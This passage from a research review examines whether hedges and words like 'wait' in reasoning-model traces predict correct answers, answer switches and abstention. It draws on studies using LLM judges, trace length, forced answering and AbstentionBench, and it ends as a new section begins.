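The evidence is too limited to conclude that difficulty explains the whole −13.9. That figure comes from eight models and three benchmarks, while the +0.6 comes from one small model on one benchmark. The thinking model also got about 88% of its attempts right, so it probably solved many problems all eight times. Each such problem contributes a difference of exactly zero, whatever the model wrote. Harder problems would be a better test.

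In contrast, Wang and colleagues found hedges denser in wrong responses than in right ones to the same question. The two results are compatible if the amount of doubt predicts correctness but its mere presence doesn't. Thinking models express doubt so readily that its presence may be close to random. On 222 of the 250 problems, Qwen3-4B acknowledged uncertainty in some of its eight attempts but not in others.

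Two of its traces show how little expressed doubt can indicate about whether an answer is correct. In one, the model is asked which direction a skater faces after she starts facing north and spins 2,250 degrees to her right. It correctly works out that this is six full turns and 90 degrees, but then wavers between east and west, writes that it is confused, and gives a wrong answer. In the other, it converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates and becomes confused about why the usual arctangent formula doesn't apply, but then derives the angle another way and gets the right answer. A count of doubt words would be similar for both traces, even though the model resolved its doubt only in the second.

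### A judge that knew the answers

Self-correction, which the judge marked when a trace revised an earlier claim, is a better sign than doubt. On the same question, the thinking model was right 26.7 points more often when it corrected itself. A correction implies an earlier mistake but may also fix it. These two effects partly cancel out across questions, because models make more mistakes on hard ones. The advantage may not last as models improve. In a family of Qwen3 models that take images, the Lift of self-correction fell from +30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to +5.9 at 32 billion.

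The largest numbers in the table are for "confidence calibration", which has an unusual meaning here. The judge was supposed to apply this label when the certainty expressed in a trace matched the strength of its reasoning. Text-model traces with the label reached the correct answer 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those without it.

That is suspiciously good, probably because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling. By the definition, a trace that ends in a wrong answer can still be well calibrated if it sounds unsure and its reasoning is weak. Almost 31% of the text models' wrong traces acknowledged uncertainty, so many could have qualified. But GPT-4o labelled only 0.6% of wrong traces well calibrated, which is at most about one in fifty of those that acknowledged uncertainty. GPT-4o seems to have mostly treated confidence as justified when the answer was right.

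Nyandwi and colleagues offer some evidence that the label isn't just another name for a right answer. Only 3.4% of the right answers that the judge considered lucky guesses had the label, compared with 95.9% of those with sound reasoning. But the judge made both decisions in the same reading of the trace, so a generally bad impression could have led it to call an answer lucky and also withhold the label.

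Their other checks don't rule out the possibility that knowing the answer influenced the judge's labels. They flipped up to 20% of the labels at random and the ranking of the behaviors hardly changed, but a judge influenced by the answer makes systematic errors, not random ones. Agreement with other judge models doesn't help if those models saw the answer too. The same-question comparison has the same problem, because the judge knew which of the eight attempts were right. Relabeling the traces with the answers hidden would address this directly.

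The result for uncertainty acknowledgment is more trustworthy. It depends on fairly literal cues such as "I'm not sure", and the judges agreed well on it ($\kappa$ of 0.71 to 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A judge who knew the answer would presumably see more doubt in wrong traces, which would push the difference below zero, but the thinking model's difference was slightly above zero.

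Judge models can also give misleading results when researchers use them to compare models at different stages of training. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had human experts label 60 sentences from the start and end of one model's reinforcement learning. The experts didn't know which stage each sentence came from. The share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to the experts, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to one judge model, even though that judge agreed moderately well with the experts on individual sentences. A second judge model found a rise, as the experts did. The sample is small, but it is enough to cast doubt on trends measured with a single judge model.

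Nyandwi and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step. On MATH-500, the share of doubtful traces rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.3%. A prompt that asked for confidence in proportion to the reasoning, relevant knowledge and attention to missing information raised accuracy to 90.6% on MATH-500 and 62.0% on the MMLU-Pro questions. The researchers note that each prompt changed several things at once. Doubt that a model expresses when told to may also differ from the doubt it expresses unprompted.

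### Trace length as a rival signal

Hard questions tend to produce longer traces and more hedges, and a longer trace has more room for words of every kind. A count of doubtful words could therefore be an indirect measure of length. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested length itself as a signal, treating shorter traces as more confident.

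The experiments used ten datasets and six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. On average, the AUROC of trace length was within about 0.03 of the AUROC of elicited confidence. The two signals overlap only partly, and for the larger models, the sum of their standardized values did better than either alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt.

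Measuring length also requires no change to the prompt and no word list. Length may be available even when the trace is hidden, because a developer that charges for the hidden trace by the token, as Google does, reveals roughly how long it was.

To explain why length works, Devic and colleagues looked at *forking tokens*, the points where a model could easily have continued in another way. If $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible next token, the entropy

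$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. A forking token is one that tends to appear where $H$ is high. "Maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" are all forking tokens for Skywork-OR1, one of the models they studied.

The number of forking tokens in a trace closely follows its length, with a median rank correlation well above 0.8 in two of the reasoning models. For OpenThinker2-32B, the two also predict correctness about equally well:

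| Signal | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.728 |
| Count of the 50 highest-entropy tokens | 0.738 |
| Length and that count together | 0.739 |
| Count of the best single token for each dataset | 0.724 |

"Maybe" was the best single token on seven of the ten datasets. Counting how often the model wrote it worked about as well as measuring the whole trace, although the researchers chose the best token using the same data they scored it on. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, who recorded only whether a word appeared, had found no link between "maybe" and whether the answer was correct.

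In the third row, adding the count of forking tokens to length raised the AUROC by only 0.011, so these words carry little information beyond length. Showing that hedges are informative therefore requires first checking that they predict correctness better than the number of tokens does.

Trace length might predict correctness only because it reflects difficulty. Devic and colleagues tested this with 10,000 mathematics problems from DeepMath-103K, a dataset in which GPT-4o had rated each problem's difficulty several times. Length and elicited confidence both predicted correctness better than chance at every difficulty level. This control is weaker than repeating the same question, because two problems with the same rating can differ a lot in how hard they are for a particular model. The researchers also acknowledge that another measure of difficulty might correlate more closely with length.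 Both signals were less predictive on questions that the model mostly failed.

The training algorithm could also by itself make wrong traces longer. GRPO, a widely used form of the reinforcement learning described earlier, divides each attempt's reward or penalty by the attempt's length. If a wrong answer has a total penalty of 1, each token gets a penalty of 0.002 in a 500-token trace but only 0.0002 in a 5,000-token trace. Training therefore discourages long wrong traces less than short ones.

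Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes this division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the division isn't necessary for the effect. But the improvement is small on average and varies by dataset. With Dr. GRPO, the AUROC rose from 0.538 to 0.683 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but fell from 0.667 to 0.628 on Folktexts, a dataset designed to include unavoidable uncertainty. The model's elicited confidence became less informative with both algorithms.

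### Where "wait" comes from

A word's value as a signal can also change when a model is trained further. Kou and colleagues traced "wait" through the training histories of open models, counting how often it appeared per 1,000 tokens when the models solved MATH-500 problems. They counted a model as using the word if the rate was at least 0.05.

| Training | Models that wrote "wait" afterwards | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
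|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that already wrote the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already wrote the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training to answer questions. In the first row, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 points while adding almost no uses of "wait". Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, for example, went from 10.8% to 91.4% accuracy and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Models evidently don't need the word to get good at mathematics, and in most cases they picked it up from text written by people or by other models.

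The timing of the increase can be seen in OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. The rate was 0.04 after pretraining, the first and longest stage, and 4.03 after mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. Nyandwi and colleagues saw a similar pattern for doubt in general when they compared two OLMo-3 versions that had gone through fine-tuning but not yet reinforcement learning. Acknowledgments of uncertainty appeared in 33.1% of the thinking version's traces and 1.0% of the instruct version's.

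The frequency of "wait" is poor evidence of how unsure a model is. Once a model uses the word, reinforcement learning can make it more common, leave its frequency unchanged or remove it. In the released OLMo-3 RL-Zero model, the rate rose from about 5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens to more than 12. When Kou and colleagues did their own training from the same base model, the rate didn't increase. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on traces full of "Wait", which brought the rate to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens, and then applied reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word no longer appeared in a sample of 3 million tokens.

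The rate also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the final OLMo-3 RL-Zero rate to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens. Many of those responses hit the length limit, so the model may have been stuck in loops.

### Testing "wait" as an alarm

To see whether the word still responds to mistakes, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether a word such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" appeared within the next two sentences. The *hit rate* HR is the share of continuations with such a word after an error, and the *false-alarm rate* FA is the share without an error. Two standard measures from signal detection theory follow from these rates:

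$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{HR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FA}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(\text{HR}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{FA})\right]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. A higher $d'$ means the word separates errors from correct steps better. A lower $c$ means the model writes the word more readily in both cases.

For "wait" alone, the results before and after OLMo-3's RL-Zero training were:

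| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The word "wait" became a better signal of errors, even though the model used it much more often. The researchers had predicted that it would lose its connection to errors as it became more common.

The ratio of the two rates measures how strongly a "wait" indicates an error. A "wait" multiplies the odds that the preceding step contains an error by 47.1/19.9, or about 2.4, in the base model and by about 2.9 after training. The evidence from the absence of a "wait" changed more. Its absence multiplies those odds by 0.66 in the base model and by 0.35 after training, which makes it a considerably stronger sign that the step is correct.

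Most occurrences of "wait" could still be false alarms, because most steps are correct. If one step in 20 contained an error, only about 11% of the base model's "waits" and about 13% of the trained model's would follow an error.

The change also depends on the kind of training. In OLMo-3 Think, which was fine-tuned on traces before reinforcement learning, $d'$ for the whole group of words rose only from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.86, in the 32-billion-parameter model. A rule for interpreting "wait" derived from one checkpoint may therefore not work for the next.

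The test covers only inserted arithmetic errors, which a model may find easier or harder to notice than its own. It also doesn't measure whether the final answer is right. A model that writes "wait" after an error may go on to fix it, so expressions of doubt can be a reliable sign of faulty steps but still predict wrong answers poorly.

### The same hedge on another dataset

Even with one fixed model, the same hedge may correspond to different accuracy on different kinds of questions. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* with seven non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o, and seven datasets. They prompted each model to include an expression such as "fairly certain" in its answer, measured how often answers with that expression were right, and used this share as the expression's confidence value on new questions.

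On new questions from the same dataset, the average calibration error was 8.2 points. On other datasets it was 17.7, slightly worse than the 16.6 from asking the models to state their confidence as a number. The ranking of the expressions also differed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. If answers with "fairly certain" were correct more often than answers with "likely" on one dataset, that might well not be true on another.

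The accuracy of an expression did correlate with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. This is the difficulty problem again. If a model writes "fairly certain" on easy and hard datasets alike, the phrase will appear with right answers on the easy ones and with many wrong answers on the hard ones.

Newer models do somewhat better on a related test. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) covers 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several sizes of Qwen3, on 11 datasets. It tests whether each uncertainty marker goes with a stable level of agreement among the model's own answers, rather than of accuracy. Agreement for each sentence in an answer is the share of additional sampled answers to the same question that do not contradict it.

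Values from one dataset again fitted other datasets less well, but how much less varied by model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error rose from 0.11 on the same dataset to 0.26 on others for GPT-5, but only from 0.11 to 0.13 for Qwen3-32B. The order of the expressions looked much more stable than in the earlier study, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models.

Much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan had counted as a kind of expression. When they left those out, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at about 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B. So for several of these models, the difference between hedging and not hedging carries over to new kinds of questions better than the difference between "probably" and "possibly". In both studies, prompts asked the models to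 use these expressions in their answers, and hedges that appear unprompted in a trace could be more or less stable.

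## Cutting the trace to see whether doubt precedes a changed answer

Expressed doubt could be a good sign that the model is about to change its answer, even if it poorly predicts whether that answer is right. To test this, researchers use forced answering to find which answer the model would give at each point in the trace, including points where it hasn't written one.

### Forcing an answer after every sentence

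Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, let a model write a complete trace and split it into sentences $R_1, \dots, R_n$. They then gave the model the question and only the first $i$ sentences, added the marker that normally ends the reasoning and the opening of an answer, and recorded the answer $A_i$ that came next. Doing this for every $i$, starting with no reasoning at all, gives a sequence $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$. The number of answer switches and the position of the last one follow from it:

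$$\text{switches} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} [A_i \neq A_{i+1}], \qquad t^* = \max\{i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\}$$

The square bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. Commitment comes at sentence $t^* + 1$ by this measure.

For the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the sequence might look like this:

| Cut | Forced answer |
|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 50 |
| After "so the answer is 53" | 53 |
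| After "Wait, 15 is on both lists" | 47 |
| After each later sentence | 47 |

Forced answering finds two switches here, while the written proposals show only one. The extra switch, from 50 to 53, replaces a guess the model made only because it was forced to answer. The switch from 53 to 47 happens in the sentence that starts with "Wait". Because the trace is cut only at the ends of sentences, the cuts can't show whether "Wait" or the fact after it changed the answer.

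### What a cut can distort

Models normally end their reasoning after reaching a conclusion, so a trace cut off mid-calculation is unlike most of what they have learned from. One effect is that the forced answer often changes for one to three sentences and then changes back. Datta and colleagues counted three to six of these brief flips per trace on questions with a numeric answer. They took the most probable answer at each cut, so random sampling didn't cause these flips. More likely, two answers were nearly tied in probability.

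To filter out the flips, they accepted a new answer only once it had held for several sentences in a row. This reduced the average number of switches on numeric questions by a factor of four to six. Saying that a model "changed its answer seven times" therefore means little unless the reader knows which filter was used.

The added text can also push a model to settle on an answer when it would have kept deliberating. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation of their own method in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, where they add "Therefore, the final answer is" after the cut. They also point out that looking only at the top answer misses shifts in probability that don't change which answer ranks first.

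Another problem with tracking the probability of an answer's first token is that different answers can start with the same token. In one of Scalena and colleagues' traces, the final answer was 49 and the earlier candidates included 420 and 406, all of which begin with the token "4". They discarded such traces, which made up about 9% of the total on average but 57% for one model on one set of competition problems.

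Cutting a trace seems much less likely to change the final answer when the cut comes right after the model has written an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, cut traces at a candidate answer and had the model finish from there. The model gave a different final answer in fewer than 0.5% of cases. However, they had selected traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times, so the model was already unlikely to change its answer.

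### How often the answer changes

Datta and colleagues tested five open-weight models, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, on four kinds of task. The ranges below cover all the models, with gpt-oss-20b run at two levels of reasoning effort:

| Task | Answer never changed | Never changed, after filtering | Switches per trace | Switches, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 59–73% | 2.2–4.3 | 0.4–0.8 |
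| Numeric answer | 8–31% | 13–38% | 6.8–13.8 | 1.1–2.7 |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 63–100% | 0.2–0.9 | 0–0.4 |
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 96–100% | 0–0.8 | 0–0.1 |

So in at least half of the multiple-choice traces, the model ended with the option it would have picked before reasoning. The paper's headline figure is that Qwen3-4B changes its answer in only 32% of queries. This is an average over all four tasks, including tool choice, where the answer almost never changes. On numeric questions, the model changed its answer in about 80% of traces, or 76% after filtering.

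Many of those numeric switches probably happen because the model finishes a calculation, not because it reconsiders an earlier conclusion. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-4B before it had reasoned at all, its accuracy fell by 60 percentage points on numeric questions, compared with 15 on multiple choice. A model forced to answer before it has done the calculation will usually guess wrong, and there is little reason to expect a "wait" before the calculation replaces that guess.

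An answer that never changes can still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the forced answer stayed the same throughout 39% of traces, but only 5% of all answers were correct. Even if every correct answer was among the unchanging ones, about 87% of the unchanging answers would still be wrong.

Kang and colleagues instead studied the candidate answers that models write in their traces. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and had gpt-oss-120b mark every line that stated one. Human annotators accepted 94% of a sample of 426 extracted candidates. The researchers call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection, and more than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged.

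By their figures, everything after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. (The token counts in their appendix imply a lower range, 15% to 41%.) The result was similar when they used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer, which shortened the traces by 30% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%.

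The models also didn't recheck more on harder problems. Six of the eight stated more candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 than on the much harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Magistral Small, for example, averaged 9.3 on MATH-500 and 3.9 on AIME. Much of this rechecking looks more like habit than a response to difficulty.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone reads a trace in which the model writes "53", then "Wait", then "47". It is natural to conclude that "wait" signals a change of answer. But there are two claims here, and they can differ enormously:

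- Doubt predicts a switch: after a backtracking word, the answer usually changes. This is about $P(\text{switch} \mid \text{word})$.
- A switch is usually preceded by doubt: when the answer changes, a backtracking word usually came first. This is about $P(\text{word} \mid \text{switch})$.

Someone reading a trace as it is generated needs to know how likely the answer is to change after the model expresses doubt. Examples of successful self-correction can't provide that probability, because they were chosen for their changed answers. They can only show how often doubt came before a change.

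Neither Datta and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues counted words of doubt, so they measured neither probability. But switches between written answers are rare, which limits how high the first probability can be if backtracking words are common. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they are very common. A word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" follows at least 50% of the answer proposals in the middle of a trace, and about 2% or less of final proposals.

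A rough estimate needs two more numbers. Assume that a trace contains eight proposals, which is towards the upper end of the 2.5 to 9.3 that Kang and colleagues found, and that 13% of traces contain more than one distinct answer. Assume also that every proposal except the last counts as mid-trace. Then 100 traces contain 700 mid-trace proposals, and a backtracking word follows at least 350 of them. Only 13 of the traces contain any switch. If each of those has one switch, and a backtracking word comes before every one, the share of these words that precede a switch is at most

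$$\frac{13}{350} \approx 3.7\%.$$

If the answer switched twice in each of the 13 traces, the share would be at most 7.4%. It could reach 26% only if the answer changed at every proposal in those traces, which is implausible. So probably more than 90% of the backtracking words that follow a proposal lead back to the same answer.

The exact percentage depends on the assumptions, but there is also a limit that needs only the 50% figure. By Bayes' rule,

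$$\frac{P(\text{switch} \mid \text{word})}{P(\text{switch})} = \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{switch})}{P(\text{word})} \le \frac{1}{0.5} = 2.$$

If a word follows at least half of all mid-trace proposals, a switch can be at most twice as likely after that word as after proposals overall. In the estimate above, the chance would rise from 1.9% to at most 3.7%. In Kang and colleagues' traces, where fewer than 10% of reflections changed the answer, the limit is 20%.

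The second claim could still be true. In the estimate, all 13 switches have a backtracking word before them, so $P(\text{word} \mid \text{switch})$ is 100% while $P(\text{switch} \mid \text{word})$ is under 4%. Even if backtracking words such as "wait" were unrelated to switching, at least half of the switches would still follow one, so it would be easy to collect convincing examples.

A backtracking word is an excellent sign that the model will keep going. Using the same numbers, about 99% of the backtracking words that follow a proposed answer come after a proposal other than the last. This is partly true by definition, since a model that writes "Wait" after an answer usually goes on to state another, even if it's the same one.

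The estimate leaves out words that don't come right after a proposal. A "wait" in the middle of a calculation may lead the model to fix a slip before it has stated any answer. This can be very useful, but it doesn't count as a switch.

### "Wait" before and after the answer settles

Two studies both cut traces and searched them for particular words. In the first, *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the correct answer through the trace. This probability often rises suddenly. To locate the jump, they compared the average probability over the four steps before each point with the average over the four steps after it, and chose the point with the largest increase. They call a "wait" before the jump a rethink and one after it a recall.

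These names describe where the word appears and don't prove what it does. The paper's examples fit the names, such as "Wait, but actually" before the jump and "Wait, but let me double-check" after it. But a "wait" that led nowhere would also count as a rethink if it came early enough.

The researchers compared R1-32B, a Qwen model trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000 reasoning traces. For each early "wait", they measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose within the next 384 tokens. In s1.1-32B, most of the increases were small, and only 1.6% of early "waits" came before a rise of nearly 100 percentage points. Rises of more than 80 points after an early "wait" were about four times as common in R1-32B as in s1.1-32B.

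This comes closest to measuring whether doubt predicts a switch, but it tracks only rises in the correct answer's probability, so it would miss a switch to a wrong answer. The figures also make "wait" look more predictive than it is, because they exclude every "wait" that came after the jump. Showing that the word itself is informative would require comparing these rises with those in stretches of the same length that start at other words.

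Hwang and colleagues also looked at the second claim by measuring the distance from the jump to the nearest "wait", which was often short. But in a trace full of "waits", almost any point is close to one, so this is weak evidence that the word triggers the jump. They describe their analysis as correlational.

They did find that R1-32B gave "Wait" a higher probability in traces that ended in a wrong answer. At the start of a new paragraph, the average was 25.8% in those traces and 15.4% in traces that ended in a right answer. The authors suggest that the model uses the word to steer a faulty trace back towards the correct answer. If so, the attempt failed in the traces where "Wait" was more probable. The comparison also mixes different questions, so some of the gap may only reflect how hard the questions were.

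Scalena and colleagues asked whether doubt marks the period when the answer is still open. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. After each sentence $i$, they forced an answer and recorded $p_i$, the probability of its most likely first token. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest increase:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This ratio is better evidence than the mere existence of a boundary, since every trace has a largest increase. The boundary's position depends heavily on the model. It came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's traces and 43% to 68% in those of gpt-oss-20b.

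The largest increase in $p_i$ may not mark the last answer switch. With $p_i$ defined this way, the increase could come when the model becomes confident in an answer that it later drops. An appendix to the paper avoids this by instead defining $p_i$ as the probability of the final answer's first token.

The researchers then counted the sentences with a marker such as "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" in their first three words. The rates were similar before and after the boundary, and no marker shifted in the same direction in all three models. "Let's" was somewhat more common before the boundary in Gemma and gpt-oss-20b, but not in Qwen3-14B. If "wait" is about equally frequent on both sides, it is almost no help in predicting whether the answer is still open. This is evidence against the first claim, although rates averaged over each side could hide a cluster of markers just before the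 boundary.

The model still uses some of the text after the boundary. In a test on AIME 2025 problems, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces and forced an answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed numbers before it. But when they changed half of the numbers after the boundary, 28% of the answers changed.

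Their sample is also limited to traces in which the model was wrong without reasoning and the reasoning made the correct answer much more likely. The results therefore describe doubt in successful traces, and markers might behave differently in traces that fail.

### Whether switches go from wrong to right

On balance, switches improve the answer. Kang and colleagues compared the accuracy of the first candidate answer with that of the final answer for 40 combinations of model and dataset. The final answer was more accurate in 35, equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. In those 35, more traces must have gone from a wrong first answer to a right final one than the reverse.

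For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. In models that the researchers fine-tuned, a candidate answer that followed a wrong one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. Extraction errors may also account for part of the gain, because an intermediate result extracted as an answer will usually count as a wrong first try.

Traces in which the model changes strategy are less likely to end in a correct answer, at least in mathematics, according to *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). They examined more than a million traces, mostly from small Qwen2.5 and Llama models that they had trained with reinforcement learning. A program first looked for cue words such as "wait", and GPT-4o then judged whether the model had really changed its strategy. Such shifts occurred in about 6.3% of traces.

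For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and other traces 16.44%. That contrast is misleading, as the results by task make clear:

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crossword clues | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour sliding puzzles | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

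About 83% of the shifts came from the Rush Hour puzzles, where the model solved almost nothing whether it shifted or not. In mathematics the gap is real, but it shrinks from 18 percentage points to about 8 in a regression comparing traces of the same problem. The apparent advantage for crosswords shrinks to about 3 points and could be due to chance.

These results are compatible with the net improvement found by Kang and colleagues, who compared answers within one trace, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces that contain a shift with traces that don't. An attempt that is going badly is more likely to contain a change of strategy, and it can end in a wrong answer even if the change helped a little.

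The study tests neither of the two claims about doubt. The program discarded every trace without a cue word, so it could not count shifts that occurred without one. The paper also reports how often shifted traces were right rather than how often a cue word led to a shift. It is hard to know how far the results apply to large reasoning models, because the paper gives DeepSeek-R1's shift rate as 5% in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

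### Uncertainty and prompted reconsideration

To test whether a shift in reasoning helps most when the model is unsure, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities in each trace and separated the most uncertain 20% from the rest. In mathematics, among the more certain traces, those with a shift were 22.9 percentage points less accurate than those without one. Among the uncertain traces, the gap was 7.4 points, and it was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero after controls for the problem and other factors. Shifts were less harmful under uncertainty, but there was no sign that they helped.

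Uncertainty also did not reliably produce shifts. Higher entropy was associated with more shifts in crosswords and Rush Hour but fewer in mathematics. The authors suggest that a very uncertain model may ramble through a mathematics problem without ever clearly changing its approach.

Reconsideration worked better when the researchers prompted it. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer each question once, then queried it again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of the 320,000 pairs of answers, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Asking the same question twice would change some answers in both directions by chance, but those changes should roughly cancel out, so the cue's effect is better measured by the net gain of about 27,000 correct answers. The gains were larger where the model's first answer was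 less certain.

For crossword clues, changes made the answer worse almost as often as they made it better (5,004 times versus 5,380). Even in mathematics, nearly a third of the changes between right and wrong replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

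## Whether doubt in the trace leads the model to abstain

A model that doubts its answer can decline to give one. If a question has no answer, perhaps because a key fact is missing, abstaining is right however capable the model is. If the question has an answer that the model will probably get wrong, the best choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. These two cases need separate treatment, partly because the evidence differs. Much of the research on answerable questions measures elicited confidence and provides little evidence about the hedges that models write unprompted.

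### Questions that have no answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions rest on a false premise, have no known answer or no objective one, depend on recent events, or leave out necessary information. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The researchers created unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems.

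The main measure is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it was supposed to count caveats and corrected premises as well as a plain "I don't know". The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
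|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into that model | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, built from that model | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training made both models slightly more accurate and much less likely to abstain. The average drop in recall was 24 percentage points.

Reasoning does not explain the whole drop. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. In the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered recall by only one or two points. The two models with large drops had both been trained on reasoning traces written by other models.

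The test procedure may also have contributed. Kirichenko and colleagues limited the reasoning to 4,000 tokens, then added a phrase such as "Final Answer:" before the model continued. Such a phrase encourages the model to give a definite answer, the same problem Scalena and colleagues acknowledged in their forced answers.

Raising s1.1's reasoning limit in steps from 512 to 4,096 tokens also didn't help it abstain. Accuracy on answerable questions improved, but recall stayed about the same on one set of altered mathematics problems and fell on another. For o1, recall on science questions was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high, so more reasoning doesn't always mean less abstention.

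### Doubtful traces, definite answers

For their main results, Kirichenko and colleagues gave the judge only the final answer. When they also gave it the trace, it counted more responses as abstentions, because the traces contained expressions of uncertainty that were missing from the answers. This raised recall but lowered *precision*, the share of responses counted as abstentions that came from questions where abstaining was right.

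Precision fell because models also express doubt on questions that they can answer. Here is an invented example with 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions:

| What the judge reads | Abstentions counted, unanswerable | Abstentions counted, answerable | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 45 | 5 | 45% | 90% |
| Trace and final answer | 80 | 40 | 80% | 67% |

In the second row, the judge flags 35 more unanswerable questions, but also 35 more answerable ones. The actual loss of precision was largest for models such as s1.1, which habitually write "Wait" and criticize their own work. So doubt in a trace is weak evidence that a question has no answer, at least in models that routinely hedge.

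The true loss of precision might be larger, because the judge's prompt included the correct label for whether the model should abstain. If that label influenced the judge, the judge would be less likely to count a doubtful trace as an abstention when the question was answerable, which would keep precision artificially high.

The comparison shows that models often voice doubt and then answer anyway, but not whether doubt makes them more likely to abstain. Testing that would require comparing how often a model abstains on the same unanswerable questions when its trace expresses doubt and when it doesn't.

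The models in this benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025. A long instruction describing when to abstain raised recall for both reasoning and ordinary models without much loss of precision, so some failures reflect how the models interpreted the task.

### What models say when stopped early

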